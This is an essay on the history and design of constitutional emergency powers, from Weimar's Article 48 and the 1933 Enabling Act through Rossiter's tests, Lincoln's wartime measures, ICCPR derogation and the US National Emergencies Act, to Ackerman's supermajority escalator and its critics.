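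Schmitt joined the Nazis in 1933, after Hitler took power. He had not supported them before then, but he soon became known as their "crown jurist". He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to remove Jewish influence from German legal scholarship. For the 1934 edition of *Political Theology*, he cut his favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a Jewish lawyer who had been his friend. In 1936 he lost his influential position after rivals attacked him as an opportunist. The Allies detained and questioned him after the war but did not put him on trial. He never returned to a university post and never apologised.

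Scholars disagree about what this implies for his earlier work. Schwab and the historian Joseph Bendersky blame ambition and think his analysis of the Weimar constitution can be separated from his later conduct. David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman see more continuity, because his hostility to liberal law and his antisemitism had already inclined him towards the regime.

The answer probably differs from one idea to another. Someone who believes that law can't bind the person who decides on an emergency will find it easier to excuse killings without trial, so *Political Theology* deserves the suspicion it attracts. The distinction in *Dictatorship* doesn't make such killings easier to excuse. It separates rulers who use exceptional powers to protect a constitution from those who use them to replace it, and people who want to protect a constitution need that distinction as much as anyone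 does.

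## Article 48 and the Enabling Act in Germany, 1919 to 1945

In 1933 Hitler's government used the president's emergency power, which Schmitt had classified as commissarial, to help destroy the German constitution.

### What the president could do

Article 48 gave the president two powers. Under its first paragraph, he could use armed force against a German state that failed in its duties under national law. The second paragraph gave him the broader power to restore public safety. *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar* (Dyzenhaus, 1997) lists the seven rights the president could suspend: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. With all seven suspended, the police could hold a printer without charge, read his letters and seize his press.

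The president faced two political checks. The Reichstag could make him withdraw a measure, and the chancellor or a minister had to countersign every decree.

The Reichstag never passed the promised law on the details, so lawyers argued about them. Most thought the president could interfere with the seven listed rights but no other article of the constitution. De Wilde's *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010) describes how Schmitt and his colleague Erwin Jacobi opposed this view at a conference in Jena in 1924, arguing that the president could also depart from other provisions if that was necessary to save the constitution's "political substance".

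### Ebert and the crisis of 1923

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, used these powers often. *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years* (Stibbe, 2024) counts fifty emergency decrees in 1919 and seventy more by the end of 1923. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 1992) gives 136 for the same five years. Some decrees applied to only one place, such as Leipzig, which spent most of a year under them.

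The worst crisis came in September 1923. Hyperinflation had ruined the currency, there were rumours of a communist rising, and Bavaria had given a right-wing politician dictatorial powers. Ebert declared a military emergency across the country and put the defence minister in charge. The army marched into Saxony and Thuringia to remove their left-wing governments but took no action against Bavaria's government, and the Social Democrats resigned from the cabinet in protest. In November Ebert transferred the emergency powers to the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, who had earlier found the idea of a legal military dictatorship attractive. Seeckt gave them back early in 1924.

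The Reichstag had meanwhile lent the cabinet some of its own power. An enabling act of October 1923 let ministers take financial, economic and social measures without a vote, but only while the same parties remained in government. It lapsed less than three weeks later, when the Social Democrats left the government. Stibbe argues that the centrist parties saw a short dictatorship on parliament's terms as a way to protect democracy and thought it much safer than leaving emergencies to the army. They were right in 1923, but the Swedish political scientist Herbert Tingsten warned in 1930 that such laws could let an authoritarian leader sideline parliament altogether.

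### How the president escaped the Reichstag's control

Heinrich Brüning became chancellor in March 1930 without a majority. That July the Reichstag rejected part of his budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it under Article 48. On 18 July the deputies voted to revoke the decree, as the constitution allowed, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day. Eight days later he issued a new financial decree. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, an index to the Reichstag's records, lists motions by Communists, Nazis and conservative Nationalists to repeal the new decree. But the new Reichstag did not meet until October, when the Nazis had 107 seats, up from 12.

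The constitution let the president dissolve the Reichstag "only once on the same ground", but this hardly limited him, since he could always find another ground. He also appointed the chancellor. He could therefore choose a cabinet that would countersign his decrees, and dissolve the Reichstag, the only body that could revoke them. Arnold Brecht, a senior official of the republic whom Dyzenhaus follows here, thought this was a worse flaw than the breadth of the emergency powers.

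After that, the threat of dissolution was often enough to keep the Reichstag from repealing decrees. According to *December 1930*, part of an online chronology of the republic, the Social Democrats voted against repealing Brüning's next set of decrees because repeal could have led to another dissolution. They had good reason to fear another election. In September 1932 Hindenburg even recorded this abuse in his dissolution order, giving as his reason the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of his latest decree.

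*Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider 1953) shows how quickly decrees replaced legislation. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. These decrees went well beyond keeping order. *December 1931*, from the same chronology, records a decree from that month that cut wages by 9 percent, reduced prices and interest rates, ended state aid for house building and banned political uniforms.

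People doubted at the time that Article 48 was meant for budget disputes. In 1930 Time's *Hindenburg into Dictator* asked whether an argument over the budget endangered public safety in a country "profoundly at peace". The magazine contrasted Hindenburg with Ebert, who it thought had acted only against riots and risings, but Ebert had also used Article 48 to control foreign currency. His economic decrees, however, dealt with a currency that was collapsing by the hour, whereas Brüning used his because he lacked the votes.

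### The Prussian case

Almost two thirds of Germany's people lived in Prussia, where a coalition led by the Social Democrats controlled the government and its large police force. The coalition lost its majority in an election in April 1932, but nobody else won one, so the ministers stayed on as caretakers.

In June the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force, and stopped the states from imposing bans of their own. Street fighting between Nazis and Communists killed 99 people. On 14 July Hindenburg signed a decree that let Papen take over Prussia, and Papen waited for violence that would justify using it. On 20 July he removed Prussia's ministers by force, claiming that they were conspiring with the Communists, and made himself commissioner.

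The ministers considered armed resistance but went to court. The State Court in Leipzig, which heard disputes between the national government and the states, refused to stop Papen while it considered the case. It ruled on 25 October, three months after he had taken over.

The court rejected Papen's claim under the first paragraph of Article 48, because he had not shown that Prussia had failed in its duties, but it upheld most of the takeover under the second paragraph. Public order had clearly broken down, and the judges thought this was enough even if the national government had helped to cause the breakdown. They left the scope of the measures to the president. They gave the ministers back only formal rights, chiefly the right to represent Prussia in its own parliament, in the Reichstag and in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states.

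*Prussian Dictatorship*, a newspaper report from that week in Papers Past, described three governments existing side by side. Hans Kelsen, a leading legal theorist, asked how the ministers could exercise even their remaining rights when the commissioner controlled every official in Prussia.

Schmitt was one of the national government's lawyers. In his closing statement, *Prussia contra Reich* (1932), he argued that who represented Prussia was a highly political question, and that such questions were for the president to decide. Hermann Heller, who appeared for the Prussian Social Democrats, replied that on this reasoning the constitution contained nothing except Article 48. The judges did not go as far as Schmitt wanted, since they insisted on their right to review the decree, but Dyzenhaus concludes that the legal limits they upheld had almost no content.

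A better judgment would not have restored the Prussian government as it was in July, because Papen had already had three months to replace its officials. Dyzenhaus still thinks a better judgment would have mattered, because Papen and Hindenburg both wanted to appear to be acting within the law. That may be too hopeful, since on 6 February 1933, a week after Hitler became chancellor, Hindenburg signed another decree that took away the rights the court had protected. The Prussian ministers sued again, but they resigned in March and the court never decided the case.

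### The Reichstag fire decree

On the night of 27 February 1933, six days before an election, an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building. The government blamed the Communists, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended, until further notice, all seven of the rights that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend.

Its second section let the national government temporarily take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order. Schneider describes how Hitler's ministers used this power in early March to install commissioners in Bavaria, Saxony and seven other states that the Nazis did not yet control. Hitler's cabinet could now take over any state on its own judgment, without the special decree Papen had needed to take over one.

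The Centre Party, which represented Catholic voters, wanted civil liberties restored. Brüning, one of its leaders, later recalled that Hitler promised a letter agreeing to do so in return for the party's votes for the Enabling Act. The letter never came. Hindenburg's chief of staff claimed in his memoirs that the government soon revoked the decree, but Schneider points out that the government never revoked or even narrowed it.

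### The Enabling Act and its five limits

The election of 5 March gave the Nazis and their Nationalist allies 340 of the 647 seats, a majority but well short of the two thirds they needed to amend the constitution. The bill they wanted went much further than the act of 1923. It would let the cabinet make full laws, including ones that departed from the constitution, and approve budgets and treaties without the Reichstag.

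An amendment also needed two thirds of the members to be present, so opponents could have blocked it by staying away. The government had the Reichstag change its rules so that members absent without excuse counted as present. The police had already arrested many of the 81 Communist deputies and kept the rest out. On 23 March the second and third readings together took about four minutes, and the deputies passed the bill by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against.

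The 444 votes in favour would have been enough even if all 647 deputies had attended, but 72 of those votes came from the Centre Party. If the Centre had opposed the bill, it would have failed with every deputy present but still passed with those who attended. The Communists' absence therefore protected the government in case the Centre voted no.

The act contained several limits that helped to reassure the other parties:

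| Limit in the act | What happened |
|---|---|
| It would lapse if another cabinet replaced the present one | The Nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg left in June 1933, and lawyers decided that the cabinet was the same as long as Hitler led it |
| It protected the Reichsrat as an institution | The government took control of the states that sent its members, then abolished it in February 1934 |
| It protected the Reichstag as an institution | The government cancelled the Communists' and Social Democrats' seats and in July 1933 banned every party except the Nazis |
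| It left the president's rights untouched | Cabinet laws did not need his signature, and in August 1934 the cabinet merged his office with Hitler's |
| It would expire on 1 April 1937 | The Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler did so himself in 1943 |

The first limit had worked in 1923 because the Social Democrats could end the powers by leaving the government. Hugenberg's departure had no such effect, partly because the 1933 text left out the clause about a change of parties and partly because no independent Reichstag or court remained to insist on the stricter reading. Schneider admits that legal scholars helped to explain the limits away.

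The expiry date did not end the act either. An all-Nazi Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939, the second time until 10 May 1943. On that day Hitler ordered his government to go on using the powers and said he might ask the Reichstag to confirm this later. Schneider compares him to Baron Münchhausen, the storybook character who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The act stayed in force until the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

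Hitler had promised to use the act only for essential measures. His cabinet made 218 laws under it in 1933. The Reichstag passed only seven more laws before the regime ended, two of them renewals of the act.

### When did the power become sovereign?

Morsey calls the fire decree the real basic law of the Third Reich because it made the state of emergency permanent. Schneider puts the turning point at the Enabling Act. They are partly dating different changes. The decree took away Germans' legal protection against the police on 28 February, but it suspended rights without repealing them, and the Reichstag could legally have demanded its withdrawal.

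The Enabling Act let the cabinet replace the constitution's basic rules, so 23 March 1933 is the better date for the change from a commissarial power to a sovereign one. Hitler also told the deputies that asking for their approval case by case would contradict the meaning of the "national rising", an argument that someone only defending a constitution would have no reason to make. In January 1934 another law explicitly gave the government power to make new constitutional law.

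The Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act using the procedure for constitutional amendments. Schmitt had argued in 1928 that an amendment could change individual articles but could not destroy the constitution as a whole. Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator, replied that two thirds of the Reichstag could change anything, even the republic. Most lawyers agreed with Anschütz, and by their standard the content of the Act was lawful, although it was unlawful by Schmitt's own standard.

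Schneider found a weaker point in the Reichsrat's vote. The Reichsrat also had to approve an amendment by a two-thirds majority, so 23 votes could have blocked it. National commissioners controlled 13 of Prussia's votes and all 7 of Saxony's, although the State Court had ruled in October 1932 that a commissioner could not cast a state's votes. Those 20 votes were therefore invalid, three short of a blocking minority, and Schneider could not establish whether any others were invalid.

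German and Allied judges disagreed about the act after the war. A French military tribunal held in 1947 that it was unlawful because the government had excluded the Communists. In 1952 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice left that question open and held that a successful revolution can create valid law. If the act rested on a revolution, it belongs with Schmitt's sovereign dictatorships regardless of the vote count. Schneider objected that seizing power does not create law until people accept it, and he thought the Reichstag's votes and Hindenburg's signature had helped win that acceptance. Brecht believed that judges and officials would probably have fought an open coup but felt bound to obey a chancellor who had come to power lawfully.

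### Bad drafting or political collapse?

An article in the legal journal JUSTICE calls the lack of full judicial review a major defect of the constitution, because no court could properly test whether the president was obeying it. Dyzenhaus agrees with the historians Karl Dietrich Bracher and Hans Mommsen that opponents of parliamentary democracy destroyed the republic by exploiting its structural problems, which would not have destroyed it on their own. He adds that other historians dispute this.

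The history of Article 48 partly supports Bracher and Mommsen. Ebert had the same constitutional powers as Hindenburg, including the power to dissolve the Reichstag, and the republic survived his presidency. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so the Reichstag could bring down any government but could not agree on another, and no rule about emergency decrees would have changed that.

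In July 1930, however, the parties that wanted to end the republic were still a minority in the Reichstag. A rule against dissolving it while an emergency decree was in force would have left Brüning to bargain with the Social Democrats, and the Nazis would have had to wait for the next regular election, due in 1932.

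## Rossiter's eleven tests and the emergency laws that followed, 1948 to 2000

Clinton Rossiter first planned to study emergency government in the United States, Britain and France. About halfway through, he decided he had to include Germany, because Article 48 had helped to destroy the republic it was meant to defend. The resulting book, *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), defends emergency power but also warns at length against it.

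Rossiter claimed that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. He applied the term "constitutional dictatorship" broadly, to martial law, acts that let ministers legislate, and even the wartime price controls that stopped an American barkeeper from charging more for whiskey in 1944 than in 1942. All of these measures were meant to end a crisis and restore normal times, so in Schmitt's terms they were commissarial. Rossiter had read Schmitt but thought Schmitt's commissarial category included too many different offices to separate a constitutional dictator from an opportunistic Caesar.

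In a chapter of Gerstle and Isaac's *States of Exception in American History* (2020), the historian Joel Isaac places Rossiter beside two other political scientists, Carl Friedrich and Frederick Watkins. All three cared less than Schmitt about who had commissioned a dictator. They asked whether he was maintaining a constitution, and how a legislature could lend the executive its power to make laws without losing control of that power.

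Rossiter's four countries can't prove his claim about survival, because all four used emergency powers and he could not compare them with a democracy that had refused such powers. His evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that a democracy can use these powers in a great war and still be a democracy afterwards.

### The eleven tests

Rossiter drew up eleven tests for judging any use of emergency power and arranged them by stage.

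| Stage | Test | Abuse it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | The power must be necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitution | Using emergency powers for ordinary political difficulties |
| Starting | The people who will hold the power must not decide to create it | A ruler who declares an emergency to promote himself |
| Starting | The government must provide for the ending at the beginning | Powers that continue because nobody arranged to stop them |
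| Starting and operating | Every use must have a basis in the constitution or the law | Officials who treat necessity as permission for anything |
| Operating | The holders may change rights and procedures no more than the crisis requires | Sending parliament home because it is inconvenient |
| Operating | The measures must not be permanent in character or effect | Lasting changes that escape ordinary debate |
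| Operating | The holders should represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution | One party using the crisis against its rivals |
| Ending | Officials must answer afterwards for what they did | Needless injury to citizens under cover of urgency |
| Ending | The holders must not decide when the power ends | A ruler who keeps finding new dangers |
| Ending | The power must end when the crisis does | Using wartime powers for peacetime aims |
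| Ending | Government must return as fully as possible to its earlier condition | Emergency methods that become normal ones |

Rossiter took the rule against self-appointment from Rome, where a consul had to name someone else as dictator. He complained that American law ignored it, since most of the president's emergency powers took effect once the president himself declared an emergency.

Rossiter had more difficulty with the requirement of a legal basis. He agreed with Machiavelli that breaking the law for a good purpose sets a bad example. But politicians are also more likely to resort to dictatorship when the constitution makes it legal and easy, as they had in Germany. He preferred narrow statutes such as Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920, under which a proclamation was valid for one month.

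For the United States, however, Rossiter also wanted to leave the president's emergency power undefined, including the power to act unconstitutionally in extreme danger. This is hard to reconcile with his own tests, because a president who breaks the constitution when he thinks it necessary acts without a legal basis and gives himself emergency power. Rossiter allowed for such a president mainly because he admired Abraham Lincoln.

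### Lincoln in the Civil War

The American Civil War began on 12 April 1861, when Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in South Carolina. Congress was not in session. Three days later Lincoln called out 75,000 militiamen under an existing law and summoned Congress to meet, but not until 4 July.

In the eleven weeks before Congress met, Lincoln blockaded the southern ports and ordered increases of about 83,000 men in the army and navy. He also had the Treasury advance $2 million to three private citizens in New York for military needs, although the constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and authorise spending. He let the army suspend habeas corpus near the military line between Philadelphia and Washington. Habeas corpus is a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether his detention is lawful. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that the president had no power to suspend it,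 and Lincoln disregarded the ruling.

Lincoln passes the test of necessity. Seven states had declared secession from the Union, and an army was forming to keep them out. Ordinary government could not have met this danger, though some of his measures may have been unnecessary.

Lincoln fails the test against self-appointment. Rossiter excuses him because he "had no alternative", but Rossiter's own account suggests that he did. Elsewhere in the book, Rossiter calls Lincoln's failure to assemble Congress immediately after the attack rather arbitrary, and he thinks Lincoln wanted to crush the rebellion without interference from an unpredictable Congress.

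Lincoln partly provided for an end to his emergency powers. He summoned Congress to meet on a set date, when its members could judge what he had done, but he set no end date for his suspension of habeas corpus.

He also fails the test of legality. In July he told Congress that he had taken some measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to approve them. It approved the military ones in August, and the Supreme Court later upheld the blockade. Congress's approval made him more accountable, but it came too late to be a real check, because the new soldiers were already in camp and the money was spent.

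Lincoln's record during the rest of the war is mixed. Congress continued to sit, its investigating committee harassed his generals, and most newspapers could abuse him freely. But in September 1862 he extended martial law to anyone in the country who discouraged men from enlisting. Rossiter puts the arrests under Lincoln's emergency powers at no more than 25,000 and believes they caused little injustice. That judgment is too generous, because many of these prisoners never faced a charge or a court, so nobody established whether they had done anything wrong.

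Lincoln does better on the test of representing all loyal citizens. Edwin Stanton, a Democrat, ran the War Department from 1862, and Andrew Johnson, also a Democrat, was Lincoln's running mate in 1864.

Emancipation breaks the rule against permanent measures. In September 1862 Lincoln announced that he would free the slaves in rebel territory, justifying this as a way to win the war. Rossiter allowed an exception for a lasting act that was indispensable, if the leader took it openly and the people or their representatives later approved it. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865, met that condition. The test still treats the best thing Lincoln did as something to excuse, because Rossiter's tests assume that the order before the crisis deserves to come back.

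Lincoln was accountable because the voters could have removed him in 1864. His officers were less accountable, because Congress's 1863 act authorising the suspension of habeas corpus also shielded them from lawsuits over arrests made on his orders.

The way the Civil War emergency powers ended fails Rossiter's tests. President Andrew Johnson, not Congress, restored habeas corpus in stages and proclaimed the rebellion over in August 1866, sixteen months after the main Confederate army surrendered. By then the powers had outlasted most of the fighting.

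After the Civil War, the government did not fully return to its earlier condition, partly because slavery had ended and partly because later presidents could follow Lincoln's example. In 1866 the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. Rossiter thought future presidents would pay more attention to what Lincoln had done than to the ruling, and he worried that Lincoln had set a precedent "for bad men as well as good".

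Rossiter accepted that no emergency government would meet all eleven tests perfectly, but wrote that completely disregarding even one violates the principles of democracy. Lincoln completely disregarded the rule against appointing himself. Either Rossiter's standard is too strict, or Lincoln, his favourite constitutional dictator, did not qualify as one for eleven weeks. The second conclusion is more consistent with the tests, and it does not rule out thinking that Lincoln was right to act.

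### The growth that remains, and emergencies that never end

Rossiter warned that every use of emergency powers changes a constitutional government permanently, "always in the direction of an aggrandizement of the power of the state". He thought it better for a country to become one-tenth a dictatorship permanently than to lose its constitutional government entirely. The tenth was a figure of speech, but a country that gave up a tenth of its remaining constitutional government in each emergency would have lost more than half after seven.

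John Dean (2002), in *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency*, found this the most chilling of Rossiter's observations. Dean had been counsel to President Nixon and was writing about the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The word "always" is too strong. Rossiter himself describes Washington between 1865 and 1917 as mostly normal, and for much of that time Congress dominated the presidents who followed Lincoln. Emergency power can leave a precedent that nobody uses for fifty years, which is less alarming than steady growth in power but harder to notice and repeal.

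The law professor William Quirk raised a different problem in his introduction to the 2002 edition, written in November 2001. Rossiter had assumed that a crisis ends and normal government returns. But the American government was now describing a war on terrorism that would last indefinitely, and Quirk argued that most of the eleven tests cannot be met in an open-ended emergency.

He overstates the number. A legislature can still insist on necessity, a legal basis and limited measures in a war with no visible end. By a strict count, an open-ended emergency makes four tests impossible to meet: providing for an ending, avoiding permanent measures, stopping with the crisis, and returning to the earlier condition. But those four make the power temporary. The rule that someone other than the holder of the power decides when it ends matters more in such a war, because no surrender or peace treaty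 will settle the question for everyone.

Rossiter knew that setting out his tests would not ensure that governments followed them. Isaac notes that Rossiter, Friedrich and Watkins all recognised that no purely legal guarantee against abuse exists. In his preface to the 1963 edition, Rossiter admitted that the book had focused on legal rules and neglected how people and societies behave in a crisis. Even so, lawmakers later enacted rules much like his.

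### Derogation under the human rights covenant

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966 and in force since 1976. Article 4 lets a state temporarily suspend some of its duties under the treaty, which is called derogation. The government must have officially proclaimed a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must immediately tell the other member states, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and must notify them again when the suspension ends.

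Even in the gravest emergency, no government may suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Nor may it imprison people merely for failing to fulfil a contract, punish them under retroactive criminal laws, or deny that they are persons before the law.

The Covenant's absolute prohibitions are a real improvement on Rossiter's list, which has none. Torturing a prisoner might pass Rossiter's test of necessity if a general argued well enough, but the Covenant forbids it whatever the argument. The list of absolute prohibitions is short, however, and includes none of the seven rights that the German president could suspend under Article 48. A modern government would therefore have to defend a measure like the Reichstag fire decree by showing that it was strictly necessary.

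In 1984, 31 experts in international law met at Siracusa in Sicily to work out what Article 4 requires. The *Siracusa Principles*, published by the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists, set out their conclusions, which are influential but not binding. A threat must affect the whole population, even if it is confined to part of the territory. Each measure needs its own justification, and a government may not derogate if the ordinary limits on rights would be enough. If rioters burned warehouses in one port, for example, ministers could ban marches near the docks, because the treaty already lets governments restrict assemblies to protect public order, but they could not suspend the right of assembly across the country.

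The experts also covered part of what the list of absolute rights left out. They held that no emergency can justify detaining someone indefinitely, or keeping a prisoner from family, friends and lawyers for more than a few days. Under these limits, Lincoln's officials would have had to release or charge many of the people they held.

Rossiter counted a depression, alongside war and rebellion, as a reason for emergency government. The Siracusa Principles are stricter and do not allow derogation from the Covenant for economic difficulties alone. The two positions differ less in practice, because a government can usually close banks or control prices without suspending any Covenant right.

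### The design of the National Emergencies Act

American law moved towards Rossiter's tests by another route. In 1973 the Senate created a special committee on emergency powers under Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Committee to Propose New Limits to Nixon Powers* (1973) reported that the committee had reviewed nearly 500 laws that gave the president special powers in an emergency. Four declared emergencies were still in force, including Roosevelt's from the banking crisis of 1933 and Truman's from the Korean War. The committee mentioned the title of Rossiter's book and concluded that emergency government had "become the norm".

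Rossiter had recommended such a review in 1948. He also wanted Congress to vote immediately on any emergency a president declared, and to have sole power to end it. Congress adopted only part of this plan in the *National Emergencies Act* (1976).

The act cancelled the powers that flowed from the old declarations, with effect two years later. For future emergencies it set up the following procedure:

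- The president declares the emergency, informs Congress at once and publishes the declaration.
- He must name each law whose emergency powers he intends to use, so a declaration no longer makes all of them available automatically.
- Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency.
- The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue.
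- The president must keep a record of his significant orders and report the emergency's costs to Congress every six months.

Congress also gave itself a fast procedure for ending an emergency. Once a member proposed a resolution to end one, a committee had fifteen days to report on it, and the full house then had three days to vote. The deadlines were meant to stop a committee chairman from protecting the president by not acting on the resolution.

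According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both houses appear to have read the act's six-month review as allowing a vote but not requiring one. The act also does not define an emergency, and it exempted several older laws, including a 1917 law granting broad power over foreign trade and finance.

### Who decides that it is over?

The table compares these rules with Rossiter's tests.

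| Rossiter's test | Covenant, Article 4 | Siracusa Principles | US act of 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary to save the state | Yes | Yes, with a definition of the threat | Missing |
| Others decide to start it | Missing | Missing | Missing; the president declares it |
| Ending provided for at the start | Missing | Partly; the state must report the planned period | Yes, a one-year term, but the president can renew it |
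| Legal basis | Yes, an official proclamation | Yes, under procedures set in advance | Yes, the president must name the laws |
| No more than the crisis requires | Yes | Yes, measure by measure | Missing |
| No permanent measures | Partly; only a temporary suspension | Partly; full restoration of rights | Missing |
| Broadly representative holders | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Officials answer afterwards | Missing | Partly; remedies and compensation for victims | Partly; records and spending reports |
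| Others decide to end it | Missing | Partly; the legislature reviews the need | Yes in 1976, much weaker since 1985 |
| Ends with the crisis | Yes, by implication | Yes, in the shortest time possible | Missing |
| Return to the earlier condition | Partly; a duty to report the ending | Yes, for rights | Partly; the powers stop, but completed actions stand |

The Covenant treats each state as a single actor. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29* (2001) describes a state as derogating "unilaterally", though it also says the main aim must be a return to normality. Other governments learn of the suspension and can object, but Article 4 does not specify whether the president, the parliament or a court should end it. The Siracusa experts went further. They required regular review by the legislature and did not accept a government's own view of necessity as conclusive, but they did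 not say that the legislature must be able to end the emergency against the government's wishes.

The American act was originally better on this point. It let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators would have been enough.

In a 1983 deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not take legally binding action of this kind without presenting it to the president. Two years later Congress changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president who wants to keep an emergency going therefore needs the support of only 34 senators.

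The yearly expiry does not make up for this, because the president can prevent it by issuing a notice. Unlike an ordinary sunset clause, the amended act requires a power's opponents to find the votes to end it, and in practice they need two thirds. Bruce Ackerman later proposed nearly the reverse, that each renewal should need a larger majority than the last.

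## New designs and new doubts after 2001

On 11 September 2001 the terrorist network al-Qaeda killed almost three thousand people in the United States. President George W. Bush declared a war on terrorism, and his government held an American citizen, José Padilla, in a navy prison without trial.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, thought neither the law of war nor criminal law suited terrorism. Treating terrorism as war exposes everyone to endless detention, because anybody can be suspected of helping al-Qaeda, whereas only a small part of humanity ever belonged to the German army. Criminal law has better safeguards, but Ackerman doubted that it could calm a frightened public or prevent a second attack in the weeks after the first. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) therefore proposed a short state of emergency in which the government could detain suspects on less evidence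 than usual.

Ackerman's emergencies are easier to start than Rossiter's but much harder to continue. He did not believe that terrorists could destroy the American state, and the emergency was meant to reassure people that the government was acting. On that view, the attacks of 2001 would fail Rossiter's test of necessity, which asks whether the power is needed to preserve the state.

### The supermajority escalator

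The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then expires unless a majority approves it, and each renewal needs a larger majority than the last until the requirement reaches 80 percent. In a legislature of 100 members who all vote, the numbers are as follows:

| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Votes that can end it |
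|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week, or two if the legislature must assemble | None | None |
| First approval | Two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| First renewal | Two months | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | Two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every later renewal | Two months | 80 | 21 |

If the governing party has 58 of 100 seats, it can approve the emergency alone, but it needs two opposition votes for the first renewal and 12 for the second. Six or seven months after the first approval, it needs 22, more than half of the opposition. Ackerman imagines a vote of 79 to 21 at this stage, which is one short and ends the emergency.

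Under the American act of 1976, as amended, 34 senators can keep an emergency going by refusing to override a veto, while the last step of Ackerman's proposal would let 21 senators end one.

He had several reasons for raising the requirement over time. Six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week, so extending the emergency should require a stronger case. A majority party would also find it harder to campaign as the nation's saviour if the emergency depended on its opponents' votes. Members who dislike emergency powers could vote for them at first, when they would pass anyway, and oppose them later without seeming indifferent to terrorism.

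This works only if enough members are willing to change sides. Ackerman cites a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for individual rights. In the Congress of 2001 and 2002, 115 representatives sided with it on 80 percent of the issues it tracked. That was more than the 88 needed to block a renewal at the last step if all 435 representatives voted, though many of the 115 might have voted differently after another attack.

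The escalator gives the government a new reason to hide its mistakes, because a scandal could lose it the opposition votes it needs. Ackerman therefore wanted the opposition to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority would choose one. The committees would see every document immediately and report to the other members before each vote, in secret if necessary. When the emergency ended, another committee with an opposition majority would have a year to publish a report on how the government had used its powers. Innocent detainees would receive full compensation.

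### How a government could get around it

South Africa already had a simpler escalator. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it by a simple majority for up to three months. Each further extension of up to three months needs 60 percent of the members. Ackerman called this a breakthrough but noted that the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats. Since renewal needed only 240 votes, the party could have extended an emergency indefinitely by itself. A further step requiring 70 percent would have left it 14 votes short.

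South Africa's rule does count all members, not just those who vote, and this matters a great deal. With the Communist deputies arrested or shut out, the German Enabling Act got over 82 percent of the votes cast, which would have been enough for Ackerman's last step, but less than 69 percent of the full Reichstag. An escalator should therefore count every elected member, including those in prison.

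Another weakness of Ackerman's design is that after an emergency expires, the majority needed to declare a new one falls by ten points every two months. A government that failed to get 60 percent would need only a bare majority two months later. It could have emergency powers for two or three months, go without them for two, and then declare another emergency. To prevent this, the constitution would need a strict definition of a new emergency and someone other than the government to apply it.

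The escalator also lets a small minority end an emergency that is still necessary. Twenty-one members could demand money for their districts in return for their votes. Ackerman accepted some of this risk because he thought an overwhelming majority would still respond to repeated and devastating attacks. He preferred the escalator to Poland's rule, which allows one emergency of up to 90 days and a single extension of 60, regardless of circumstances. Like Machiavelli, he feared that officials would break the law if it left them no way to deal with a real danger.

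### A separate constitution for bad times

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Laurence Tribe of Harvard and Patrick Gudridge of the University of Miami replied that the whole plan was a mistake. They complained that Ackerman had specified the votes but not the powers. He usually wrote as if the main power would be preventive detention, but elsewhere he seemed to allow an open-ended list of measures. It was also unclear whether Congress would choose the measures in advance or during the crisis, or whether the president would choose them.

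This is a serious gap, because the escalator limits how long an emergency lasts but not what the government may do in it.

Ackerman admitted that his plan had no chance as a constitutional amendment, so he wanted Congress to enact much of it as an ordinary statute. Tribe and Gudridge also objected that such a statute would either add no powers to those the constitution already allowed or be unconstitutional. Congress may suspend habeas corpus only in a rebellion or invasion, and Ackerman had argued at length that the struggle with al-Qaeda was not a war.

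That objection is strong in the United States but does not apply to a country that puts the escalator in its constitution, as South Africa did.

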